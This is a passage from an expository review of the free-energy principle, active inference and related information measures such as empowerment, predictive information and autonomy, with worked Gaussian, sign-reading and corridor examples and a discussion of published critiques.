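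### From a boundary to a belief

For each state of the blanket, there is an average external state and an average internal state. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, ask when one can work out the average external state from the average internal state. The rule for doing so is called the synchronisation map. It exists only if any two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. For example, many different patterns of light on the retina may lead to the same activity in the visual cortex. One can work out the scene from that activity only if the same scene caused all of those patterns.

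The synchronisation map does not exist for every system. Da Costa and colleagues show that it exists with probability 1 for a Gaussian distribution with randomly chosen couplings between inside and blanket, as long as the inside has at least as many dimensions as the blanket. Friston and colleagues likewise restrict the straightforward use of the principle to things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory ones. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, stresses that a blanket alone is not enough. Interpreting the inside as inferring the outside also requires the steady state and the synchronisation map.

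Da Costa and colleagues introduce beliefs by definition, assigning to each internal state μ a probability distribution q over external states. This distribution is centred on the value that the synchronisation map gives for μ and has the same spread as the true distribution p(external | blanket). The two distributions are therefore identical whenever the internal state equals its average for the current blanket state. This definition is an observer's rule, much like the interpretation map of Virgo and colleagues, rather than an assumption or a discovery about the bacterium.

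### Variational free energy

Variational free energy compares that belief with the true distribution and adds the surprise of the blanket state:

F = KL( q(external) ‖ p(external | blanket) ) − ln p(blanket)

Logarithms in this section are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Because the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is never negative, F is never less than the surprise of the blanket state. If F is 5 nats, the surprise is at most 5 nats, and reducing F to 3 nats lowers this upper bound to 3.

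F can fall in two ways. A change in the internal state can bring the belief closer to p(external | blanket), which reduces the divergence but doesn't change the surprise of the current blanket state. Action can change the blanket state, for instance when a bacterium swims to where its receptors detect a more usual concentration of sugar. Friston and colleagues associate the first with perception and the second with action.

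Why would anyone use F when surprise is the quantity of interest? Calculating p(blanket) directly means adding up the probabilities of every external state that could have produced the blanket state, which is usually impractical. But F can also be written as

F = E[−ln p(external, blanket)] − H(q)

where the expectation E is over the belief q, and H(q) is the entropy of that belief. This version requires only the joint distribution, which is the generative model, and a guess about the external state. It replaces an intractable sum with an optimisation problem, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it for that reason.

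In the derivation from a steady state, Friston and colleagues stipulate that q equals the true distribution, so the divergence is zero and F equals the surprise. They point out that only the divergence drives the optimisation in ordinary variational inference, whereas it contributes nothing in their derivation. They ask whether describing such a flow as inference is tenable or "just teleological window-dressing".

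### A Gaussian example

Suppose that the external state η, the blanket state b and the internal state μ are single numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Its precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance matrix, is:

| | External | Blanket | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **External** | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Blanket** | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| **Internal** | 0 | −1 | 4 |

In a Gaussian distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent once the rest are known. The zeros in the corners therefore make b a Markov blanket. Given b, the average of η is −b times the off-diagonal entry divided by the diagonal one, which is b/2. The variance is 1 divided by the diagonal entry, or 1/2. In the same way, the internal state has an average of b/4 and a variance of 1/4. The average external state is twice the average internal one, so the synchronisation map doubles the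 internal state. If the entry linking the blanket and the internal state were 0 instead of −1, the average internal state would be 0 for every value of b, and there would be no map.

At b = 4, the average internal state is 1, and the map turns it into a belief centred on 2 with variance 1/2. This is exactly the distribution of the external state given b = 4. For internal states in general, the divergence works out as (2μ − b/2)², so the free energy is

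F = (2μ − b/2)² + 9b²/8 + 0.51

The last two terms are the surprise of the blanket state. At b = 4, an internal state of 1 gives F = 18.5 nats, all of it surprise. Raising the internal state to 1.5, which corresponds to a belief centred on 3, raises F to 19.5 nats. The surprise is so large because b has a standard deviation of only 2/3, so a value of 4 is six standard deviations from the centre. Even the best available belief, centred on 2, explains this value poorly, because an external state of 2 would on average go with a blanket value of about 0.7.

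Da Costa and colleagues include the internal state in the last term of their formula, which becomes −ln p(blanket, internal). This adds a penalty for improbable internal states. Here the penalty is also smallest at b/4, so the internal state with the lowest free energy stays the same.

All these results come from the steady-state distribution, which doesn't determine how the three variables influence each other. One system with this distribution has the following flow, with independent noise of unit strength on each variable:

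- external: −η + b/2
- blanket: η/2 − 3b/2 + μ/2
- internal: b/2 − 2μ

Here inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. But one can add a circulating flow, as Da Costa and colleagues do in an example of their own, and get a second system with the same steady-state distribution:

- external: −η + 3b/2 − 4μ
- blanket: η/2 − 3b/2 + μ/2
- internal: 2η − b/2 − 2μ

The internal and external states now act on each other directly. If b is 4 and η is 2, the external state's rate of change is lower by 2 per unit of time when μ is 1.5 than when μ is 1. In the first system, the internal state has no direct effect on the external state. Yet the blanket, the synchronisation map, the beliefs and the free energies are identical in both systems, so an observer who knew only the distribution couldn't tell whether the blanket was a physical barrier.

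### What "model" means at this stage

The generative model in the derivation is the steady-state distribution. In the example, it is the table of nine numbers, which describes the inside, the blanket and the outside together. Nothing inside the system stores or consults the table. At this stage, saying that the system has a generative model means that an observer can write its steady state with the external state as the cause and the blanket state as the effect.

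The formalism doesn't determine which side does the inferring either. Friston and colleagues note that one could swap the labels "inside" and "outside" and describe external states as tracking internal ones. In the example, the reverse map halves the external state and gives a belief about the internal state with variance 1/4. A pond would then have beliefs about the bacterium in the same sense that the bacterium has beliefs about the pond. Friston and colleagues treat this as a form of synchrony between the two. Using the word "belief" to pick out what is special about agents would require a further condition.

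The derivation also doesn't show that the system computes anything. A thermometer's reading and the air temperature may well meet all the conditions, but a steady correlation between two things doesn't mean that either is calculating. Nor does it establish the consistent updating that Virgo and colleagues require of a system that has a model. In the example, the average internal state depends only on the present value of the blanket, whereas the counter in the first section carried forward the evidence of every earlier reading. A steady-state distribution describes how beliefs correspond to the world at one moment, but it can't by itself show that successive beliefs follow from one another by Bayes' rule.

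The same reading also gives the system goals. Da Costa and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory and active states and show that the average active state, given the sensory state, minimises free energy. The system then looks like a controller that holds its variables near a target, and with further assumptions it resembles the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use in most control systems. Da Costa and colleagues interpret the steady state as the agent's preferences or goal. The target is therefore wherever the system is most likely to be, so this interpretation cannot describe an agent that wants something it hardly ever gets. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's food-avoiding agent fails by a standard of viability that a scientist supplies, but a standard taken from the steady state would count whatever the agent usually does as its goal.

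In simulations, "model" means something more concrete. Friston and colleagues describe a simulated arm whose movements look like handwriting. The programmer gives it a generative model in which a series of points attracts the finger in turn, governed by equations normally used for predators and prey. The real external states are just the positions of the joints, which obey Newton's laws. The simulation uses the generative model's equations, and the programmer deliberately made that model different from the world it concerns. The derivation from a steady state doesn't show that a bacterium contains anything similar. In active inference, the subject of the next section, the modeller starts by building in such a model and adds planning by expected free energy.

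### The 2013 argument and its critics

The derivation above combines recent versions. Earlier ones differ from it, but the differences are often hard to see because the versions share a vocabulary. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) attributes some of the confusion in the literature to dense presentations of the theory. Friston set out the argument for living systems in *Life as we know it* (2013). He claimed that the actual internal state of a system encodes a belief about the outside, and that the flow of internal and active states is a descent on the free energy of that belief. He called this the free energy lemma.

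Biehl, Pollock and Kanai's *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020, revised 2021) reconstructed this argument in six steps and found that three of them fail independently. Its first objection is that the 2013 paper defined the blanket by which states influence which, while later papers defined it by independence in the steady-state distribution, and neither definition implies the other. In one counterexample, four variables each decay at a rate of 1 and act on their permitted neighbours with a strength of −2/3. The inside and outside variables don't directly influence each other, but their entry in the precision matrix is −12/85 instead of zero, so they remain correlated even when the blanket is known. In another system, inside and outside are independent given the blanket despite direct influences between them.

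Biehl and colleagues also constructed systems that satisfy both definitions but for which the free energy lemma is false, because no belief determined by the internal state alone has the required property. The lemma holds if the belief can also depend on the blanket, but it is then trivial, since one can define the belief as p(external | blanket).

The third problem arises even where the lemma holds. According to the 2013 proof, the divergence between belief and true distribution has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum, and the two distributions must be equal. But a quantity whose slope is zero everywhere is constant, and the constant can have any value. Biehl and colleagues gave examples in which the divergence is arbitrarily large. The proof was meant to show that the internal states solve a problem of inference, but in these examples they do not appear to.

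Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to the first version of the critique within weeks. They agreed that some of the observations were correct but denied that any undermines the principle. On the blanket, they accepted that early papers had not stated that the principle applies only where the independence arises from sparse coupling, which rules out certain circulating flows between inside and outside. They called much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission". They also described Friston's monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), as the most comprehensive treatment available, but noted that it had not been externally peer reviewed and contained at least one technical error.

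They answered that the size of the divergence doesn't matter. If the gap between free energy and surprise is the same everywhere along the line of average internal states, the two have the same slopes and the dynamics look the same. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant gap. One can avoid the issue by stipulating that the belief is exact, but then nobody can say what form it takes. Or one can commit to a form, such as a Gaussian, and accept that the system only approximates approximate inference.

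This defends the equations better than it defends calling the internal states beliefs. In the Gaussian example, suppose that an observer adds 10 to the centre of every belief. At each average internal state, the divergence is then 100 nats for every value of b, so the gap is constant, as required. But every belief is wrong by about 14 standard deviations. If such beliefs are as acceptable as accurate ones, the dynamics give no reason to call the internal states beliefs about the outside.

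### Average states and actual states

By the time of the reply, Friston had also changed which states encode the beliefs. In the 2013 argument, it was the system's actual internal state. From the 2019 monograph onwards, it is the average or most likely internal state for a given blanket state, and Friston, Da Costa and Parr say that the interpretation as inference holds only "in expectation – or on average". Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples don't affect this version, but they regard it as a different theory and doubt that the internal states still encode the beliefs. The average internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it can't contain any information that the blanket state doesn't.

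In the Gaussian example, the blanket state, and therefore the average internal state, shares about 0.14 bits of mutual information with the external state, but the actual internal state shares only about 0.013 bits. If an observer applies the doubling rule to actual internal states, the resulting beliefs differ from the true distribution by 1 nat on average. A fixed belief centred on zero, which doesn't use the internal state, differs by only 1/9 of a nat. This system is noisy enough that the observer would do better to ignore the internal state, but using it could help in a system where it followed the blanket state more closely.

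Friston and colleagues point out in the reply that neuroscientists routinely average the brain's responses to many presentations of a stimulus to find the typical response. But an animal that has to react to one sound on one occasion has only its actual state to work with. The 2022 paper gives a better answer by introducing "precise particles", things with so little internal noise that their actual states are always close to their most likely ones. Individual neurons are noisy, but the average activity of thousands of them is nearly noise-free, and Friston and colleagues suggest that living things in general are large enough for their noise to average out. This would restore the link between beliefs and actual states, but it adds an empirical assumption that may not hold for a bacterium with a few copies of some of its molecules.

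### From states to paths

The other main change is to the first assumption. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), by Aguilera and colleagues, listed the conditions that the derivation requires and found conflicting interpretations of some of them in the literature. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel accepted that their mathematics was largely correct and that formulating the principle in terms of states is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectured that formulating it in terms of paths, the whole histories of the states, would restore its explanatory power. Friston and colleagues give a version of the path-based formulation in their 2022 paper, and *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) belongs to the same line of work.

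Independence is easier to obtain for paths. If we know how the system started and the entire history of its blanket, the only remaining uncertainty about the outside's history comes from its own noise, because only the blanket and the outside itself directly influence the outside. The same is true of the inside. Since the two sources of noise are independent, so are the two histories. This argument requires sparse coupling but not a steady state, and the counterexample with four variables no longer applies. The second system in the Gaussian example, however, fails this test because its inside and outside influence each other directly.

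Paths also help with the question of whether the Bayesian description is window-dressing. Engineers use Bayesian filters to track hidden quantities, such as an aircraft's position, by updating an estimate as each new measurement arrives. Friston and colleagues show that, for a system without active states, the equation for the most likely internal path has the same form as the equation of a general Bayesian filter. If the system has active states, the result requires it to be a precise particle, which has almost no noise. Friston and colleagues claim that this takes the argument beyond "as if". It does go further than a steady-state distribution can, because a filter has to update its estimates over time as well as match the world at each moment. But the internal states still stand for estimates because the derivation defines them that way, and the filter's equations rely on approximations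 that are exact only for linear flows. A system whose most likely path matches a filter's behaves as a filter would, but this leaves open which of its parts, if any, play the roles of the estimate and measurement model in an engineer's filter.

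## Active inference: agents built around an explicit model

The designer of an active inference agent knows which part of it is the model because they put it there, just as an engineer knows which part of a filter holds the estimate and which holds the measurement model. Researchers use the free-energy principle to redescribe the motion of an existing system as inference. In active inference, they start by writing down a generative model, then work out what an agent with that model would believe and do. *The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018) describes active inference as a process theory, a proposal about how living systems might actually minimise surprise. Researchers can use it to build a robot or to fit a model to an animal's recorded choices. The animal's behaviour can then be evidence against the fitted model, although no behaviour could be evidence against the free-energy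 principle itself.

Many of the doubts about the derivation in the previous section therefore don't affect the method. De Vries grants that reading internal states as beliefs "is not forced by the dynamics themselves" and says that in a synthetic agent it is a design decision. Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples don't apply to a robot whose programmer stores its beliefs in a labelled variable. By the same reasoning, a successful robot wouldn't show that a bacterium has beliefs. De Vries distinguishes a "high road" to active inference, which starts from physics, from a "low road", which starts from probability theory. He takes the low road in his own account for engineers.

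### One cycle

The modeller first lists the hidden states that the world might be in and the observations that the agent might receive. The generative model then gives the probability of each observation in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and the agent's initial beliefs. The modeller also supplies a preferred distribution over observations. The agent repeats the following cycle:

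1. It predicts the next state and observation from its current beliefs and its last action.
2. It receives an observation.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, or by minimising variational free energy if the exact calculation would take too long.
4. It gives each policy, meaning a sequence of future actions, a score called expected free energy.
5. It picks a policy, with lower scores more likely to be picked, and carries out the first action.

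In the version that *Normative active inference* (2025) describes, the agent infers the states separately for each policy, repeating the calculation until its beliefs about past, present and future stop changing. It computes the scores only after that.

For a single future step, the expected free energy of a policy π is

G(π) = KL( q(o|π) ‖ p_C(o) ) + E[ H(p(o|s)) ]

where o is the future observation, s the hidden state, q(o|π) the distribution of observations that the agent predicts under the policy, and p_C(o) the preferred distribution. The first term is the risk, which measures how far the predicted observations diverge from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states it expects. For policies with several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

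Despite the name, expected free energy differs from variational free energy in more than timing. It averages over observations the agent might make, while variational free energy depends on one the agent has already made. Expected free energy is also not a bound on surprise, as Friston and colleagues point out.

Active inference writes preferences as probabilities, so the same kind of quantity represents both what the agent expects and what it wants. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) explains that planning here runs in reverse. The agent assumes that it will reach its preferred state, then infers which actions would most probably have taken it there.

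### Two signs

Suppose that food is on the left or the right with equal odds, and that the agent's preferred distribution assigns probability 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding none. The agent has time to read one of two signs before choosing a side. The working sign always points to the food, and the broken sign points left or right at random. The agent knows which is which. Its first policy is to read the working sign and follow it, and its second is to read the broken sign and guess. Their scores, in nats, are as follows.

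| | Working sign | Broken sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the sign | 0 | 0.693 |
| Risk of the meal | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| Expected free energy | 0.105 | 1.204 |

If the agent knew where the food was, it would know what the working sign read, so that sign has no ambiguity. It still couldn't predict the broken sign, whose ambiguity is the entropy of a coin toss, ln 2 or 0.693. Following the working sign leads to food every time, so the risk is the divergence of certain food from a preference of 0.9, which is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. A guess finds food half the time, which gives a risk of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.511. The agent has no preference between the readings "left" and "right", and both signs read "left" half the time, so reading either sign adds no risk. Once the agent has chosen a side, the location of the food determines whether it eats, so the meal adds no ambiguity.

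The agent prefers the working sign because the information lowers the score G of reading it. The usual rule makes a policy's probability proportional to e^(−G), and e^(−G) is 0.9 for the working sign and 0.3 for the broken one. If nothing else distinguishes the policies, an agent that samples from this distribution reads the working sign three times in four. De Vries also allows the agent to always take the most probable option, in which case it never reads the broken sign.

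The calculation depends on the agent working out, before it reads the sign, what it would believe and do after each possible reading. If the sign reads "left", it would believe that the food is on the left and go there, and likewise for the right. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) introduced this recursive way of scoring policies. If the agent scored only fixed sequences, such as "read the sign, then go left", it would expect to find food half the time even with the working sign, and the risk would be 0.511 in both columns.

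*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) writes out the recursion, in which an action's score is the score of its immediate consequences plus the average score of the actions that would follow each possible observation. The agent therefore searches a tree that branches at every action and every observation. With two actions and two observations per step, a ten-step plan has over a million branches. If there is a second agent to cooperate with, the tree alternates between the two agents' actions and grows even faster.

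### Is the agent curious or just hungry?

Researchers often present the balance between seeking food and seeking information as an advantage of active inference. The two-signs example supports this less than it seems to. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that expected free energy can also be written as

G = −(information gain + utility)

Information gain is the average change in the agent's beliefs about hidden states after an observation, and utility is the average logarithm of the preferred probability of what it observes. Both policies yield 0.693 nats of information. The agent gains this information at the sign if the sign works, and at the meal if the sign is broken, because finding or missing the food reveals where it was. The utility of the sign readings is also the same for both policies. The entire gap of 1.10 nats comes from the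 utility of eating, so an agent that cared only about food would prefer the working sign by the same margin.

*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) similarly concludes that Bayesian decision theory also assigns value to information when decisions come in sequence. Seeking information is therefore not a distinctive prediction of the free-energy principle.

The two theories disagree in other cases. Suppose one bush always has fruit and another has fruit nine days in ten, and the agent can't tell whether the second has fruit until it gets there. The preferred distribution is still 0.9 for fruit and 0.1 for no fruit. Neither choice has any ambiguity, because the state of the bush determines what the agent finds. The reliable bush has a risk of 0.105, while the unreliable bush has none, because its predicted distribution matches the preferred one exactly. The agent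 therefore prefers the unreliable bush, which has the lower score. An agent that maximised utility alone would choose the reliable one. If the modeller changes the preferred distribution to 0.99 and 0.01, the reliable bush has the lower score, 0.01 against 0.14. Nobody would say that an animal wants to miss one meal in ten, so the modeller has to choose these numbers with some care.

Researchers also dispute whether the information term follows from free energy at all. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), which concerns decisions by agents that can't observe the state of the world directly, cites earlier work showing that simply extending variational free energy into the future does not produce exploration. De Vries gets the information term by adding two "epistemic priors" to the generative model. One favours policies that keep the range of future states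 wide, and the other favours states that produce informative observations. Minimising variational free energy in the usual way then yields expected free energy, plus a penalty for straying from the model's predictions and a term for habit. He concludes that choosing policies this way introduces no new principle. This is mathematically correct, but the priors have the particular form the decomposition needs, so the agent seeks information because its designer gave it a prior that favours doing so. De Vries also argues that exploration emerges in large agents composed of smaller ones, whose internal noise averages out. This argument brings back assumptions about steady states and boundaries that the low road was supposed to avoid.

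### What the modeller has to supply

An active-inference agent is built with a sensory channel, a set of possible actions, a generative model and preferences encoded as probabilities. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's calculation of semantic information required none of these as separate parts. Active inference can show what a system with these parts can do, but not whether an agent must have them. One could also keep the same loop and replace expected free energy with another score, as the next section describes.

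De Vries (2026) sketches a robot football team to show how engineers would apply the method now. Each player's sensory states include camera and lidar signals, its control states include running and kicking, and its internal states encode beliefs about the ball, the opponents and its teammates' plans. Each player prefers states such as being in a scoring position. A player whose view of the ball is blocked moves to see better before committing to a run or a pass. Engineers don't have to program this behaviour separately, because a policy that leaves the ball out of sight gets a worse score.

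De Vries defines risk over hidden states instead of observations, so the robot's preference is for being in a scoring position, not for receiving the matching camera image. The choice matters when the sensors can be fooled. An agent that prefers the taste of food would score a convincing artificial flavour as highly as a meal, while one that prefers to be fed would score the meal higher if its model represents the difference. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) treats risk over observations as a substitute that is most useful when the generative model is still unknown or changing.

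De Vries argues that active inference avoids a well-known difficulty in reinforcement learning, which is that a person has to specify the reward the agent learns to maximise. An active-inference agent minimises the same functional whatever its task, and its goals are expressed as preferences in its model. But somebody still has to specify those preferences, and choosing their strength is the same kind of decision as setting the size of a reward. For example, raising the preferred probability of food from 0.9 to 0.99 widens the difference in utility between food and no food from 2.2 nats to 4.6. De Vries says that his discussion of agent design assumes a practitioner who specifies the generative model, including the preferences. The agent can learn unknown parameters, and researchers are working on agents that choose the structure of their own models, though he regards it as an open question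 how this would fit into the software architecture he recommends.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, object that words such as "belief" and "preference" attribute human-like cognition to systems that may contain only statistical or physical mechanisms. This objection is stronger when a cell is redescribed in these terms than when a robot has an explicit probability distribution in its memory. They also argue that encoding beliefs and preferences explicitly can take more computation than learning a policy more directly. There is little evidence on performance. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* mentions earlier work that combined active inference with a sampling-based tree search and achieved state-of-the-art results on RockSample, a standard test problem. De Vries offers no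 benchmark comparisons. He reports that most of the advantages he claims have appeared only in small-scale experiments, and calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated".

### From homeostasis to imagined futures

Organisms have no design specification to consult, so the method can't establish which kind of generative model, if any, a given organism has. In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) describe three grades of model and ask what each would allow a creature to do.

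The simplest agent is an imaginary creature based loosely on *E. coli*. It has a fixed expectation that nutrient molecules will occupy its receptors, and empty receptors produce an error signal. If the error is smaller than it was a moment ago, the creature keeps swimming in the same direction. If the error has grown, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is homeostasis, a reaction to deviations from a fixed target. The creature can't tell a passing fluctuation from a real decline, so it may tumble out of a rich patch, and it keeps no map of where it has been.

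The second creature has a hierarchical model, in which higher levels track slower changes. Corcoran and colleagues imagine it living in a fluid that thickens on cold nights, so that swimming takes more energy. With an internal clock, the creature can learn when in the day this happens and slow its metabolism in advance. They call this kind of anticipatory regulation allostasis. The creature keeps to its schedule even on an unusually warm evening, much as a traveller's body keeps to the old time zone after a long flight. The schedule is right on average, but the creature adapts slowly when conditions change abruptly.

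The third creature can predict what would happen under policies it hasn't carried out. It might compare a shady world with one where scattered sunlight could dry up a patch of nutrients, and decide that tumbling is too dangerous in the sunnier one. It can also act to find out which of these worlds it is in. Expected free energy applies only to this creature, because computing it requires a model of the consequences of actions. The other two minimise only variational free energy.

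Corcoran and colleagues propose that cognition begins with the third kind of model, so an organism is cognitive only if it can detach itself from the present and consider alternatives. They are unsure which real species belong to each of the three grades. Real *E. coli* integrate information from several sensory channels and adjust to regularities in their surroundings, and Corcoran and colleagues suspect that every existing organism may have at least some capacity for allostasis. They also allow that bacteria might be cognitive. They would be persuaded by evidence that *E. coli* actively seek out information that reduces ambiguity to plan their next movements, unless a simpler mechanism explained the behaviour equally well.

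This test would be hard to pass. Every tumble gives a bacterium new information, since it then samples the water in a new direction, but a bacterium following the rule "tumble when things get worse" gets that information without any planning. An experimenter would have to find bacteria choosing a movement because it was informative, in a situation where the simple rule predicted a different movement.

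Corcoran and colleagues call even their simplest creature an agent, but they don't use the word for a creature that only adjusts its internal states, for instance by slowing its metabolism as food runs out, and never acts on its surroundings. Such a creature would starve unless it happened to live in a perfect niche. In their scheme, an agent must be able to act, and a cognitive agent must also be able to plan. A minimal agent therefore doesn't need the kind of model that de Vries's robots use to evaluate policies.

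The simplest creature still has a model in Corcoran and colleagues' sense, because they hold that any organism embodies expectations about its environment. But the model adds little to the explanation of what this creature does. Someone could predict all of its behaviour by knowing only that it swims on when more receptors are occupied than before and tumbles when fewer are. Corcoran and colleagues leave open whether the free-energy principle is more than a useful way of describing behaviour.

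Semantic information doesn't correspond to their grades either. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's food-seeking agent has some, but it would fail the test for cognition because it never considers an alternative to walking towards its target. A creature that could imagine many futures might pass the test, but if food were always within reach, it might have no semantic information about where its food was.

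## Empowerment and other information measures, and how they combine with active inference

Semantic information depends on a viability function, and an active-inference agent depends on preferences. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that uses neither. They observed that very different creatures benefit from having more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach new places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Empowerment measures such options by how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses.

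### Empowerment in a corridor

The capacity of a communication channel is the largest amount of information that a sender can get through it to a receiver. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actuators as the sender and its own sensors, at a later time, as the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A ; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor value after the last of them. The maximum is over all probability distributions of A, including those the agent would never follow. Although mutual information is symmetric, capacity has a direction because it assumes that someone can set the actions freely and then observe the sensor value.

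Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later introduction, show that in a world without randomness the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent lives in a corridor of five cells, senses which cell it is in, and can move left, stay or move right. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. In any of the three middle cells, the three actions lead to three different cells, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At either end, staying and walking into the wall have the same result, so the agent can reach only two cells and its empowerment is 1 bit.

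Longer action sequences change the picture:

| Number of steps | Cells 1 and 5 | Cells 2 and 4 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 4 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

An agent that maximises one-step empowerment has no preference among the middle cells of the corridor. With two steps it prefers the centre, and with four it has no preference among any of the cells, because it can reach the whole corridor from anywhere. So the modeller's choice of horizon can determine what the agent does.

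The choice of sensor matters just as much. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor determines which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the corridor agent could sense only whether it was in cell 1, its one-step empowerment would be 1 bit in cells 1 and 2 and zero everywhere else, though it could still move just as freely. Klyubin and colleagues intended empowerment to depend on what the agent can sense. They write that a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, this influence doesn't count towards your empowerment.

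### Who needs the model?

A scientist who knows the rules of the corridor can calculate the empowerment of an agent that has no internal model. But an agent that calculates its own empowerment in order to seek it has to predict what its actions would do. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which may be wrong if its world model is poor. They hypothesise that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. They also mention a stronger hypothesis, that organisms actually compute empowerment, but do not propose it for biology.

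Knowing the current situation also increases empowerment. Suppose the corridor agent is equally likely to be in any of the five cells and doesn't know which. Moving left then takes it to cell 1 with probability 2/5 and to cells 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1/5 each, and moving right gives the mirror image. These outcomes overlap so much that the agent's empowerment is only 0.4 bits, compared with an average of 1.35 bits when it knows its cell. Nearly a bit of its control therefore depends on telling situations apart, which may take a memory or a second sensor but does not require a simulator.

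### Options without goals

Empowerment measures what an agent could do with a body more than it measures agency, so a high score doesn't make something an agent. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a body and its environment, rather than as a score for whatever controls the body. The corridor agent's empowerment would be the same if coin tosses chose its every move. A parked car has considerable empowerment, with or without a driver, if we count its steering wheel and pedals as actuators and its instruments as sensors.

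Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the agent gets what it wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare empowerment with a measure based on a person's chances of attaining each of a range of goals. They prove that empowerment sets an upper limit on how much a person's behaviour can reveal about which goal they are pursuing. But if an interface were wired so that pursuing each goal reliably produced the wrong outcome, an observer could still tell the goals apart, while the user would attain none of them. In simulated random environments, the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

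The same thing can happen in the corridor. If someone swaps the controls for left and right, the agent's empowerment stays the same, but an agent that didn't know about the swap would walk away from its food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's value of information would be negative for that agent. Empowerment doesn't reflect this problem because its formula doesn't include food.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment maximiser won't seek a goal that someone else has set unless the goal state offers many options. A two-step maximiser would wait in the centre of the corridor even if its food were at one end. They do derive the goal of survival from empowerment itself. A dead agent can't influence anything it senses, so death has zero empowerment and the maximiser avoids it. But the hungry agent in the corridor would go to its food only if its horizon were long enough to include starvation.

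### Measures that need no actions

Predictive information is the mutual information between past and future sensor values. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, write it as a difference:

I(past ; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

The score is high when an agent's experience is varied but predictable. An agent that never leaves one cell of the corridor scores zero, since its experience doesn't vary. If the agent picks left, stay or right at random, its experience is varied but hard to predict, and successive sensor values share about 1 bit of information. If it patrols from end to end, they share 1.5 bits. This is below the maximum of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, because the agent visits the ends less often than the middle cells, and because you can't tell from a reading of "cell 3" which way it is walking.

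A position sensor on a conveyor belt that ran back and forth along the corridor would also score 1.5 bits. Predictive information requires a sensor but no action channel. Neither the sensor nor the thing carrying it needs a model, because the scientist can estimate the probabilities from a record of the readings.

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich and colleagues proposed a measure of autonomy in 2008 that requires no sensor either. It starts from a division between system and environment and asks how much the system's present state X adds to the prediction of its next state, for someone who already knows the environment's history:

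autonomy = I(Xₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | history of the environment)

A weathervane scores close to zero because the history of the wind already predicts where it will point next, and its previous direction adds almost nothing. A clock scores much higher because its present reading predicts its next one and its surroundings don't.

The formula goes wrong when a system controls its environment. Suppose a robot paints each of its planned moves on a nearby wall. Someone could predict the robot's next state from the wall alone, so the robot would score zero even though it had determined everything on the wall. Bertschinger and his colleagues suggest leaving out the environment's history when the system has full control. If the system and environment influence each other, the scientist needs to know which of them caused the correlations, and sometimes both did together.

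David Krakauer, Bertschinger and others developed related measures in 2020 in their information theory of individuality, which tries to find individuals instead of assuming them. A scientist draws a candidate boundary, calculates how much information the system inside it carries from its past into its future, and compares the result with those for other boundaries. The organismal form includes all the information that the system's present state carries about its next state, while the colonial form includes only the part that the environment's present state doesn't already provide. A driven form covers individuals that depend heavily on their surroundings. No form requires a cell wall, so a scattered colony could qualify as an individual.

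| Measure | Action channel | Sensor | Model held by the agent | What the scientist needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent calculates its own empowerment | The probability of each sensor value after each action sequence |
| Predictive information | No | Yes | No | The joint distribution of past and future sensor values |
| Autonomy | No | No | No | The joint distribution of system and environment over time, and sometimes the causal links |
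| Individuality | No | No | No | The same joint distribution for every candidate boundary |

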